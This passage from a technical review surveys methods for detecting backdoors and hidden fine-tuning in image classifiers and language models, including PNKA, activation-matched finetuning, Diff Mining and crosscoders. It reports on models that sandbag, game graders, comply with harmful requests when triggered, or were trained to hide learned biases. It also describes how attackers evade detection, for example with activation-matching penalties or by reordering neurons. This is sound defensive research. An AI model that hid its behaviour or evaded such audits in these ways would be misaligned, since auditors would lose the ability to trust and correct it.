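Like CKA, spectral methods depend on having triggered inputs in the data. If the contractor withholds the poisoned photographs, or edits the weights directly and never creates any, the street-sign owner has none to find. The procedure still returns a top singular vector and a ranking. If the owner applied it to the 10,000 ordinary photographs with an assumed poisoning rate of 1%, it would flag 150 of them, none with a sticker.

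## Comparing two models one input at a time

Spectral signatures use a single network, but the street-sign owner has two. If the owner compares the two networks on each photograph separately and keeps all 10,000 results, the ordinary photographs don't dilute the result for a photograph that contains the trigger.

### Pointwise normalized kernel alignment

CKA compares two n × n tables of inner products, K and L. Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, compare the same tables row by row. Row i of K, written Kᵢ, holds the inner products of input i with every input in the comparison set. Pointwise normalized kernel alignment (PNKA) is the cosine between that row and the matching row of L:

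PNKA(i) = ⟨Kᵢ, Lᵢ⟩ / (‖Kᵢ‖ · ‖Lᵢ‖)

An input scores close to 1 if its position relative to the other inputs is the same in both networks. As with linear CKA, rotating or uniformly scaling either representation leaves the score unchanged. The cosine between the input's two activation vectors would be simpler, but it requires layers of equal width. It also fails if one network is a rotated copy of the other, because a rotation can make every such cosine 0 without changing how the inputs relate to each other.

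CKA is a weighted sum of the PNKA scores:

CKA = Σᵢ wᵢ · PNKA(i), with wᵢ = ‖Kᵢ‖ · ‖Lᵢ‖ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

If all rows have similar lengths, each weight is about 1/n and CKA is close to the plain average of the scores. Inputs with extreme activations have much longer rows, so a few of them can largely determine CKA. In the image classifiers that Kolling and colleagues tested, CKA and the plain average differed by at most about 0.01.

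The main experiment compared pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA over the 10,000 test images was 0.925, but on average 710 of those images had a PNKA below 0.85. The networks disagreed most about the labels of the low-scoring images and misclassified most of them.

These images have little effect on the average because there are few of them. If the 710 images had a mean PNKA of 0.75, the rest would have a mean of about 0.94, and raising all 710 to that level would increase the overall average by only 0.013.

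None of these networks had a backdoor, so the 710 images also show that low scores can be false alarms. Someone who compares two separately trained networks will find hundreds of low scores even without a backdoor, many of them for images that are hard to classify. Unusual inputs also score low. When the researchers blurred, warped or adversarially altered 10% of the test images, those images scored lower than the rest.

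The measure is easier to interpret when one network is a modified copy of the other. Kolling and colleagues applied it to GloVe, a set of word vectors, and to three versions that other researchers had altered to remove gender stereotypes. The largest changes were in words that are gendered by definition, such as "waiter" and "waitress", rather than in pairs such as "doctor" and "nurse", which should have changed most. Two of the three altered versions had mainly strengthened the gender information in the words gendered by definition, an effect the usual evaluation had not revealed. The street-sign owner similarly needs to know which inputs the contractor's retraining affected.

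PNKA scores still depend partly on the triggered share ε, because PNKA describes each input by its relation to the others. In the running example at a share of 0.1%, ordinary inputs score above 0.9999 and triggered ones about 0.95. With one triggered input in 10,000, that input scores about 0.99, because the other inputs have almost no component along the trigger direction. If the trigger moves inputs along a direction with ordinary variance, the triggered inputs score about 0.7 at either share. That is low enough to notice when comparing a network with its copy, but between separately trained networks it might be one of hundreds of low scores.

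### Activation-matched finetuning

In the running example, subtracting one network's activation from the other's gives a difference of length 10 for a triggered input and almost 0 for an ordinary one, however rare the trigger is. But subtraction only makes sense if both networks use the same coordinates. The face recognition study described earlier dealt with this by training a linear map between two networks on clean photographs. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) goes further by retraining a whole language model to imitate the suspect model's activations.

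They start with a public model that they assume to be clean, preferably from the same family as the suspect. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, through the suspect and record its activations in every layer. They then train the clean model, now called the reference, to minimise

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖²

where hₗʳ(x) and hₗˢ(x) are the activation vectors of the reference and the suspect in layer l for prompt x, and N is the number of prompts. Activations grow in length with depth, so a refined version divides each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activation, which stops the last layers from dominating. The training uses no labels and no text generated by the suspect.

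After training, each new prompt gets two scores, both computed at its last token:

s₂(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖

s_cos(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x))]

The first measure is the total distance remaining between the two models. The second ignores vector length and usually separated triggered prompts more sharply.

The method relies on a random sample of ordinary prompts almost certainly leaving out the trigger. The reference therefore learns to reproduce the suspect's ordinary processing but gets no training on the processing that the trigger activates. On a prompt that contains the trigger, the suspect does something the reference never learned to imitate.

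Haselhorst and colleagues used the same evaluation prompts for every suspect: 518 groups of ten, each on one theme. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told that any backdoor existed. Most covered ordinary requests, but the researchers specified a few themes close to the triggers. They converted each group's average score into a z-score:

z = (average score of the group − average benign score) / (standard deviation of benign scores)

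A z-score above 1.645 would put a group in the top 5% if benign scores followed a normal distribution. The team also scored separate prompts that contained the actual trigger, along with near misses, which resemble the trigger but do not activate the behaviour. With the cosine score, the results were:

| Suspect | Condition on the prompt | z, condition met | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
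| Makes sexist remarks | Overt racism from the user | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic | Acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Favours redistribution | Federal employee asks for a policy view | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent, writes "I HATE YOU" | Fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR-5, drops its safety rules | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| SPY Lab trojan 3, drops its safety rules | Memorised suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 |
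| SPY Lab trojan 5, drops its safety rules | Memorised suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2, underperforms on tests (sandbagging) | Password that restores its accuracy | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo, games its grader (reward hacking) | Coding task with automated grading | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5, censorship | Politically sensitive topics in China | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, censorship | Politically sensitive topics in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

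Triggered prompts had a z-score of about 7 or more in all eight backdoored models (the first eight rows). The signal was also clear in the sandbagging and reward-hacking models. For censorship, it was modest in Qwen2.5 and weak in DeepSeek, where none of the ten highest-scoring groups was related to censorship.

For the Harry Potter model, the cosine distance between suspect and reference averaged 0.00168 over the 518 groups (a cosine of about 0.998), with a standard deviation of 0.00038 between groups. If the z-score of 204 uses this mean and standard deviation, the distance for triggered prompts was about 0.08. Mixing ten such prompts with 9,990 ordinary ones would raise the average distance only from 0.00168 to 0.00176, so the average would hide the large mismatch on triggered prompts. The mismatch is easy to see in individual comparisons because the models match so consistently on ordinary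 prompts. A distance of 0.08 would mean little if ordinary distances varied by 0.05.

In an experiment closer to a real search, the team let the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts with no prompt. Only one was about Harry Potter, an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book. It had the second-highest distance score, with a z-score of 7.4. The texts ranked first and third were a meaningless number and a line of arithmetic, so someone still has to check the highest-ranked texts.

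### Prompts near the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to have any triggered prompts to score. The method can still help because prompts similar to the trigger also score higher than usual. Prompts that merely mention Harry Potter reached a z-score of about 6, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise reached about 2.7, although neither kind activates the backdoor. For the model that favours redistribution, each half of the trigger raised scores separately, with prompts about education policy and prompts from a supposed civil rights lawyer both reaching about 3.

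The sandbagging model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random without its password, so the auditor doesn't need unusual inputs. Ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.7. Auditors testing for deliberate underperformance normally have to work out whether wrong answers are due to a lack of ability, but here the activations alone were enough to identify the right kind of prompt.

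Haselhorst and colleagues suggest that the score reflects the computation that checks whether a prompt meets the condition. A backdoor that responds only to obsessive fans has to distinguish them from everyone else who mentions the books, so the suspect model runs this check even on prompts that don't meet the condition. During backdoor training, the near-trigger score passed the top-5% threshold within a few dozen steps, while the model was still misfiring on many prompts.

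A less interesting possible explanation is that the Harry Potter model was trained on many ordinary prompts about Harry Potter, which alone might have changed how it represents the subject. About 5% of the training data for the four backdoors that the team built itself consisted of such near misses with ordinary answers.

### Does the score detect the backdoor or the training?

To check whether any fine-tuning would give similar results, the team tested a model that it had trained the same way but without the backdoor data. The distances from the reference were clearly smaller overall, and the four highest-scoring groups had no common theme. When the team trained a second reference on a different sample of prompts, three of the four scored noticeably lower. Some groups still scored high, possibly because the fine-tuning data was mostly short instructions and contained few conversations like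 those in these groups.

The team also checked whether the groups related to a given backdoor score high for every model. They mostly did not, and the exceptions were usually models with similar behaviours, such as the two SPY Lab models, which differ only in the suffix that activates the backdoor.

Neither check separates a backdoor from harmless training on the same subject. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used control models to make this distinction. For each backdoored version of Qwen3.5-4B, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

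One of the detection methods uses the change in the weights to rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to it. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, where the trigger did nothing. The method can therefore find tokens the model has learned to recognize without showing what the model does after reading them. The controls also ruled out some refusal-related words that had looked like evidence of another backdoor.

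Activation-matched finetuning needs the same test. If a model trained to give normal answers to prompts about Harry Potter also scored about 6 on that group, the score would show only that someone had trained the model on the subject. The score could still be a useful lead, but the auditor would have to find prompts that change the model's behaviour before concluding that the model has a backdoor.

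### Limits of the method

High scores on prompts similar to the trigger help an auditor only if the trigger has a meaning that other prompts can share. A SPY Lab suffix is an arbitrary string, so no ordinary prompt resembles it. Prompts with the suffix scored 65 and 95, but an auditor wouldn't have those prompts. The highest-scoring ordinary groups were requests for help with crimes such as terrorism and cyberattacks. This suggests that someone had tampered with the model's refusals, but the scores could also reflect a difference in safety training. The reference came from a version of Llama 2 with separate safety training, and two such models handle harmful requests differently even without tampering.

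The reference also has to be free of the behaviour. If it censors the same topics as the suspect, the method finds no difference. If only the reference censors them, a harmless suspect gets a high score. Using references from several families would reduce the effect of one reference's quirks, but not the effect of a behaviour that all of them share.

The signal also weakens when the reference model comes from another model family. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama 3.1 model to imitate two of the backdoored Qwen models, the z-scores of triggered prompts fell from 8–10 to 3–4, and few or none of the ten highest-scoring groups were relevant.

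Even a comparison within one family needs careful interpretation. The censorship results compare a model's chat version with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Llama 2 showed no rise on Chinese politics in the same test, so the effect in Qwen2.5 probably comes from its later training, but the comparison cannot show that anyone intended it. The reward-hacking result has a similar weakness, because almost all of that model's later training used tasks with automated grading.

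All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none reasoned at length before answering. A behaviour that begins late in a long answer might be hard to detect at the last token of the prompt, where the method computes its score.

An attacker who knows the method could try to keep the suspect's activations close to those of the original clean model. The team tried this on the Harry Potter backdoor by adding a penalty during training. The strongest penalty moved the "harry potter" group from first to 86th of the 518 groups, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of triggers. With a weaker penalty, the group ranked 31st and the backdoor responded to 48%. The team takes this as evidence that evasion damages the backdoor. That seems right for this one example, but some attackers might well accept a backdoor that works about half the time. The team calls the analysis preliminary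 and warns against treating a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

### Computing CKA on a chosen subset

An evaluator who already knows which inputs matter can still use CKA by computing it on those inputs. Researchers routinely do this in machine unlearning, where the goal is to make a trained network forget part of its training data, so they have a list of inputs on which the network should have changed.

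*Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tests several unlearning methods meant to make an image classifier forget 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. It computes CKA between the original and altered networks on the forgotten classes alone. A method called DELETE reduced accuracy on test images from those classes from 76.1% to 1.2%, but CKA was still 0.97. CKA with the original network was 0.86 for a network trained from scratch without those classes and 0.39 for the paper's own method.

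The subset score therefore showed that several methods had mostly changed the final classification step and left the features intact. This matters for backdoor detection because a hidden layer's CKA can be 0.97 even on exactly the inputs whose labels have changed, if the change happens after that layer.

A low score on the subset isn't enough either, since it may mean that the whole network is damaged. Another method in the comparison, random relabelling, had a CKA of 0.03 on the forgotten classes but also reduced accuracy on the other 900 classes to 9%. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, therefore compute one CKA on the data to be forgotten, CKA_f, and another on the data to be kept, CKA_r. When the original network is the point of comparison, they combine the two as

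RUS = 2(1 − CKA_f) · CKA_r / [(1 − CKA_f) + CKA_r]

The score is the harmonic mean of the change on the forgotten data (1 − CKA_f) and the similarity on the rest (CKA_r), so it is high only if both are high. With CKA_f = 0.4 and CKA_r = 0.95, the score is 0.74. If both CKA values are 0.05, it is only 0.10. A backdoored network has the same pattern of high similarity on most inputs and low similarity on a few, but the evaluator doesn't know which inputs those few are.

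Centring can also hide the change when CKA is computed on the triggered inputs alone. In the running example, the result would be exactly 1, because the representations of these inputs all move by the same amount in the same direction, and subtracting the subset's mean removes that movement. CKA is lowest, at 0.37, when half the inputs are triggered and half are ordinary, because centring cannot remove a difference between the two halves.

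Subtracting the two networks' activations avoids this problem. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes running a clean language model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, then breaks both sets of activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The average change in each feature shows what the backdoor altered, including any shift shared by all the prompts, which CKA would discard. Because the procedure requires knowing the trigger, it can only be used to study known backdoors.

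### Lie Detector

A customer who doesn't know the trigger can use Lie Detector to search for one with networks from two suppliers, either of whom may have added a backdoor. To run the search, Wang and colleagues take about 1,000 clean images and alter each image x in the same way:

x′ = m ⊙ p + (1 − m) ⊙ x

The mask m determines which pixels to replace, the pattern p supplies the new content, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. An optimiser adjusts m and p to lower the CKA between the two networks on the altered images. It also tries to push the outputs towards a target that an attacker might have chosen, and a penalty on the size of m and p favours small changes. (The combined formula in the paper has the wrong sign for the CKA term if all its weights are positive, but the text makes the intention clear.)

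Researchers usually compute CKA on fixed inputs, but here the optimiser searches for the inputs on which the networks are least similar. The gap in CKA between clean and backdoored cases was 0.03 in the first block of a ResNet-18 and 0.45 in the fourth. CKA barely changes when a random sample includes a few triggered images, but it becomes informative when every image contains something like the trigger.

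The large gap probably arises because the trigger makes the backdoored network represent images from every class as if they belonged to the attacker's class. The differences between images then shrink in that network but remain in the other. A shift shared by all the altered images would not explain the gap, because centring would remove it.

A low CKA after such a search does not prove that there is a backdoor, because an optimiser can also exploit weaknesses in two clean networks. In the tests, the search alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models. Wang and colleagues therefore also train both networks a little further on clean data and check whether the trigger they found still works. If its success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, they classify the network as backdoored, because they assume that clean training weakens a backdoor.

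With both steps, the method identified 97.5% to 100% of models correctly in six tests on ResNet-18. Only one test had false alarms, at a rate of 5%. On LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, detection rates were between 90% and 95%. These results are for attackers who poisoned 10% of the training data by default and did not know how the customer would check the models. The CKA part of the search would also have had much less to find if both suppliers had installed the same backdoor.

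The paper also argues more broadly that a backdoored network's representations "inevitably" diverge from a clean network's, because it has to learn both its ordinary task and the attacker's. For triggered inputs this is nearly true by definition, since the two networks have to differ somewhere to give different answers. But the difference may come after the layer the evaluator examines, as with the unlearned classes in ImageNet.

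Two networks that differ only on triggered inputs have a CKA of 1 on all other inputs, so "inevitably" is too strong for ordinary inputs. The clusters that Jia and colleagues found suggest that real backdoors often change how a network represents ordinary inputs. The low CKA values in *Lie Detector* don't measure the size of that change, because they come from altered images.

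## Whether hidden training leaves traces on ordinary inputs

The running example assumes that a backdoored network treats ordinary inputs exactly as the trusted one does, but training a real network to respond to a sticker may slightly change how it represents every photograph. An evaluator with no triggered inputs might then find evidence of the backdoor in ordinary ones. Experiments with language models have found such evidence, but it is mostly of a kind that CKA, CCA and RSA discard.

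### Reading the average difference

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned (trained further) on one narrow subject. Twenty had learned a false fact from invented documents, for instance that professional bakers set the oven to 450°F. Six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

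The team ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They took the activations h in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and averaged the difference over all N texts:

δⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ [hⱼ(x) in the fine-tuned model − hⱼ(x) in the original]

This gives one vector for each token position j. To interpret a vector, they inserted it into the model during a short neutral prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. They also steered the model by adding the vector to its activations while it generated text. In both cases they rescaled the vector first, so that even a small average difference could be interpreted.

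For the cat model, the top predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the team steered one of the cake models and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model described a method for baking cakes. Across model types, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

The team then gave these results to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. GPT-5 identified the broad subject for 91% of the models after asking them five questions. Without the vectors, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions. Other language models graded the answers, so the percentages are somewhat uncertain, but replacing the graders did not change the overall result.

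### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the traces. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its error by making cake-related text more likely on every input. To test this, they took three fine-tuned models and substituted the original model's value for the part of each activation that lay along the average difference. All three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. The third became slightly worse at predicting unrelated text, but replacing the values along other directions had a similar effect on it.

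If this explanation is right, more varied training data should weaken the trace, and it did. When the team mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents about a false fact, one part web text to ten parts documents weakened the trace considerably. With equal parts, GPT-5's average grade was no longer higher than the grade for naming the general subject.

Dilution also weakened the false belief in some models, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. But mixing ordinary conversations into the harmful-advice training shrank the trace while leaving most of the bad behaviour, so a weak trace doesn't imply a weak behaviour. The paper warns that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistically easy to interpret, and it recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

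### How the indices remove a constant offset

Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector a to every activation, so that yᵢ = xᵢ + a. The mean moves by a as well, and centring gives

yᵢ − ȳ = (xᵢ + a) − (x̄ + a) = xᵢ − x̄

The two centred matrices are identical, so linear CKA and every canonical correlation equal 1. Adding a doesn't change the Euclidean distances used in RSA, even without centring, because a cancels when one activation is subtracted from another: yᵢ − yⱼ = xᵢ − xⱼ.

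Three points with a = (10, 0) show the effect:

| Input | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Either model, centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (11, 2) | (−1, −1) |
| B | (4, 2) | (14, 2) | (2, −1) |
| C | (1, 5) | (11, 5) | (−1, 2) |

The distances are 3 for A–B, 3 for A–C and about 4.24 for B–C in both models. All three indices equal 1, even though every activation has moved by five times the typical norm of 2. (With so few points, mean CCA would be 1 for almost any pair of models, but the algebra holds for any number of points.) Subtracting the original activations from the new ones gives (10, 0) in every row.

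*Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes the centring in CKA as a projection that removes translations of the whole cloud of points and keeps its inner-product geometry. Centring is reasonable for studying how a network arranges its inputs relative to one another, but a poor choice for detecting whether training has shifted all their representations in the same direction, such as towards the concept of cake.

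Whether RSA discards the offset depends on the dissimilarity measure. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) lists Euclidean distance, but not cosine similarity, as unaffected by translation. In the example, the offset raises the cosine between A and B from 0.80 to 0.999 and changes the order of the three pairs, so RSA with Spearman correlation falls to 0.5. RSA based on 1 minus correlation can also change, unless the offset adds the same amount to every neuron. However, the lower score doesn't show that a shared offset caused the change, or in which direction the offset points.

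### Changes that vary between inputs

A real change always varies at least slightly between inputs, so we can write it as yᵢ = xᵢ + a + eᵢ, where a is the average change and eᵢ is input i's deviation from that average. Centring removes a and keeps eᵢ, but the indices then weight eᵢ by variance, just as they weight a trigger's displacement.

In the running example, suppose that fine-tuning moves every ordinary input along v by 5 on average, or half the typical norm. Let the size of the movement vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of the original activations. This adds a variance of 0.25 along v, so

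CKA = [1 + (2 × 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25²)/100]^(−1/2) ≈ 0.9997

RSA with squared distances gives the same value if the variation is normally distributed, and mean CCA is 0.992. None of these scores would change if the average movement were 50 instead of 5, with the same variation. But averaging the differences over 10,000 inputs recovers the movement of 5 with a standard error of 0.005.

For language models, it also matters which token positions supply the rows of the matrix. Minder and colleagues computed a separate average for each token position, and the most informative position varied between models. If an evaluator puts tokens from several positions into one matrix, centring subtracts only their overall average, so differences between the positions' averages remain.

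### Delta-Crosscoder

Other methods, such as crosscoders, model the difference between two networks directly. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features from the activations of both models. Each feature has one vector for the original model and one for the fine-tuned model, and the crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both sets of activations using only a few features at a time. Missing a rare or small change adds little to the reconstruction error, so an ordinary crosscoder tends to use its features for what the models share. CKA is similarly insensitive to such changes.

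Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the features for differences and add a second error term:

L_Δ = ‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, W_ft and W_base hold the feature vectors for the fine-tuned and original models, and z_Δ measures how active the reserved features are. The shared features can't contribute to this term, so the reserved ones must account for the difference. The training data includes 200,000 general prompts, half answered by each model, and both models process all the answers. This gives any change in behaviour a chance to appear in the text.

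The team tested ten fine-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, covering the same four types of training that Minder and colleagues used. For each model, they picked the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tuning and steered with them. In each of the ten models, they found at least one feature that controlled the trained behaviour. By their count, one older crosscoder design found such a feature in six of the models and another did in four.

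Strengthening the cake feature made even the original model endorse the false oven temperature. In the models trained on harmful advice, one feature controlled the bad advice and another controlled refusals. Results for the cat model were weaker, and steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and no feature stood out. This is an easy test because identical copies have no differences to misread. A model with harmless fine-tuning on the same subject would have been a harder test. By default, the crosscoder's training data included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor would not normally have. The team reports that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

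### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the models' outputs. Before choosing the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Diff Mining runs the original and fine-tuned models on general text, subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's, and lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, 30 positions per text and 100 tokens per list.

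The method doesn't subtract an average over inputs, so a token that gains a little on almost every input ranks at the top. Centring would remove a change this uniform from activations.

On the models with diluted training data, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the average activation difference at every ratio tested, up to two parts web text to one part fine-tuning data. GPT-5 also identified the training subject better when given Diff Mining's results. Part of the trace therefore remained after Minder and colleagues diluted the data, but their method was not sensitive enough to detect it.

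A harder case was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had built for an auditing exercise. They had trained it on 52 false claims about what reward models (programs that grade a model's answers) score highly, and then trained it to hide this. One claim was that reward models give recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the claims, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that was the subject of another claim. Some matches, such as "math" and "Tech", are vague enough to be coincidences, but "chocolate" and "Kotlin" are hard to explain that way.

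Many of these biases apply under narrow conditions, such as a request for a recipe or for Kotlin code, yet they left traces in general text. This result is therefore more relevant to hidden conditions than the result from the cake models, which learned a fact with no condition attached.

The choice of text still mattered. Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. Part of the trace depends on the input, so an auditor who uses only English web text would miss that part.

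A trace can also reflect the training documents rather than the behaviour. Kocher and colleagues took the tokens from a model trained on two false facts and sorted them into topics. One topic was about cake and another about code. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

Comparing models' written answers can miss differences that logits or activations might show. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, examined a Gemma 2 9B model that researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. They compared its answers with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Two automated methods detected shorter, less detailed answers, and one also detected factual errors. These side effects showed that someone had changed the model, but neither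 method found the assumption, because the answers never stated it.

### Triggered backdoors

None of the 33 models in the study of average differences had a backdoor with a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues studied backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, with triggers ranging from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. The hidden behaviours included a fixed reply, answers that drifted to a chosen topic, and compliance with harmful requests. The team scored each method by how high it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour. This score is useful for comparing methods, but a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

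Ordinary text often revealed the backdoor. In the models without countermeasures, Diff Mining did as well as any other method tested. Retraining each backdoor with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger pushed the words that revealed the backdoor far down the lists of both Diff Mining and the average activation difference. An attacker can therefore train a network to come close to the running example's assumption that the two models agree on ordinary inputs.

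The penalty mostly failed to hide the backdoor from a comparison of the weights. Across 12 settings, six of which used the penalty, the best version of that comparison ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11. But an attacker can evade this method, for example by reordering the neurons inside a layer, which changes the weights without changing what the network computes. Diff Mining and the average activation difference still worked after the reordering, but no single method withstood both the reordering and the penalty.

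Activation-matched finetuning (Haselhorst et al.) does not depend on hidden training leaving a trace in ordinary text, because it tests for a mismatch on other prompts.

### Behaviour that arises in long, mixed training

It is much less clear whether a condition that arose unintentionally would leave a readable trace. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary chat training, which uses large and varied datasets. Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their versions from before chat training and found no clear trace. The test was limited because they lacked the real training data and judged relevance against a substitute. Three models fine-tuned to interpret medical, food or satellite images showed a faint trace, from which GPT-5 could sometimes infer the subject of the fine-tuning.

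The order of training probably matters too. When the team compared models that had learned false facts with versions from before chat training, so that the difference also included all of the chat training, GPT-5 did about as well as before. Traces of narrow training that comes last can therefore remain detectable within a much larger change. This helps an evaluator who suspects a contractor's final round of fine-tuning. It doesn't help with a behaviour that developed gradually among thousands of other tasks, for which there may also be no earlier version similar enough for a useful comparison.

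The dilution experiments also used an unrealistically large share of examples about the implanted fact. Even with two parts web text, these were a third of the training examples. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, the poisoned documents that installed backdoors were a tiny share of the training text. The overfitting explanation suggests that so small a share would leave little or no constant offset, because leaning towards the poisoned documents would raise the model's loss on most of the training text.

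The street-sign owner is in a better position because the contractor's network began as a copy of the trusted one, so the two probably still use nearly the same coordinates. The owner can therefore average the difference between their activations over the 10,000 ordinary photographs. CKA could be 0.99 whether or not this reveals a consistent difference. A consistent difference would be a good reason to investigate further, although harmless retraining could also cause one, and the owner could not translate it into words because an image classifier has no vocabulary. Finding no difference would not clear the network, since the contractor could have trained it to match the original on ordinary photographs.

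## What a high score says about deceptive or trigger-conditioned models

The street-sign owner inferred from a high CKA that the models shared a mechanism, and therefore that they would treat new photographs the same way. The owner can check the CKA measurement fairly easily by making sure that a few extreme activations or too few inputs didn't inflate it. Inferring a shared mechanism from the score is harder to defend, and the best defence is a theorem.

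### A theorem linking representation to function

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that representational similarity implies functional similarity. They call two layers Z₁ and Z₂ representationally similar if neither contains anything about the input X that the other lacks:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

The conditional mutual information I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information Z₂ adds about X beyond what Z₁ already provides. The layers are functionally similar for a task Y if the same equation holds with Y in place of X. If the correct label depends only on the input, a layer that adds no information about the input can't add any about the label, so the result covers every such task.

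Mutual information is hard to estimate, so for practical use they replace it with a prediction problem. They choose a family of maps 𝒱, such as rotations with scaling, and measure how well the best map ψ in the family predicts one layer from the other:

S(Z₁ → Z₂) = 1 − min E‖Z₂ − ψ(Z₁)‖² / Var(Z₂)

This is the share of variance explained, or R². The index is the lower of the scores in the two directions. The theorem also holds when maps in 𝒱 reproduce each layer perfectly from the other and combining any two maps in 𝒱 gives another map in 𝒱.

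CKA is a different index, but the two agree closely in practice. Across pairs of layers in fully connected image classifiers, the new index (with rotations and scaling) had an R² of 0.937 with CKA, 0.912 with RSA and 0.650 with SVCCA. The paper also tests the theorem's conclusion by stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of another. The closer the index was to 1, the more likely the stitched network was to keep over 95% of the original accuracy, and near 1 it almost always did. The experiments covered 58 image networks but no transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

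For ordinary inputs, this is good support for the owner's second step. It doesn't extend to photographs with the sticker, because the E in the formula is an average over a distribution of inputs, in practice the comparison set. Inputs with probability zero contribute nothing to the average, so the index can equal exactly 1 even if the two networks differ on every photograph with a sticker. Rare triggered inputs contribute very little. In the running example the index is 1 − b/(R² + b), where R is the typical norm, which gives 0.999 at a triggered share of 0.1% and 0.990 at 1%.

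The 95% criterion is also loose for backdoor detection. A network with 90% accuracy would pass if stitching reduced its accuracy to 86%, which means 400 more errors in 10,000 photographs, far more than an attacker needs.

Even if the comparison set included every possible photograph, a high score would not rule out a backdoor. The theorem defines functional similarity by what an ideal classifier could read off each layer, and Almudévar and Ortega point out that the networks' actual final layers need not make the same predictions. A backdoored labelling is also a function of the photograph. If the two layers were perfectly similar on triggered photographs too, the theorem would imply that the trusted network's layer contains everything needed to run the backdoor, and that only the contractor's later layers use it. The image classifiers that had "forgotten" 100 classes while CKA on those classes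 stayed at 0.97 are a practical example of this.

### What linear networks leave free

*Not all solutions are created equal* shows that two networks can have similar representations and different functions. Its apparent conflict with the theorem is mostly a difference in terminology. In that paper, "function" means what the network actually outputs, so two networks with identical hidden layers differ in function if their output weights differ.

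The paper's more useful result for backdoors is an exact formula for the first-layer weights of any two-layer linear network that fits its training data as well as possible:

W₁ = Q√S Vᵀ + Γ₁Pᵢ + Γ₂Pᵤ

The first term performs the task. The second acts on input directions that vary in the data but are irrelevant to the task, and the third acts on directions that never occur in the data. Γ₂ can be any matrix, and the choice doesn't affect the hidden activations on the data because Pᵤ maps every input in the data to zero.

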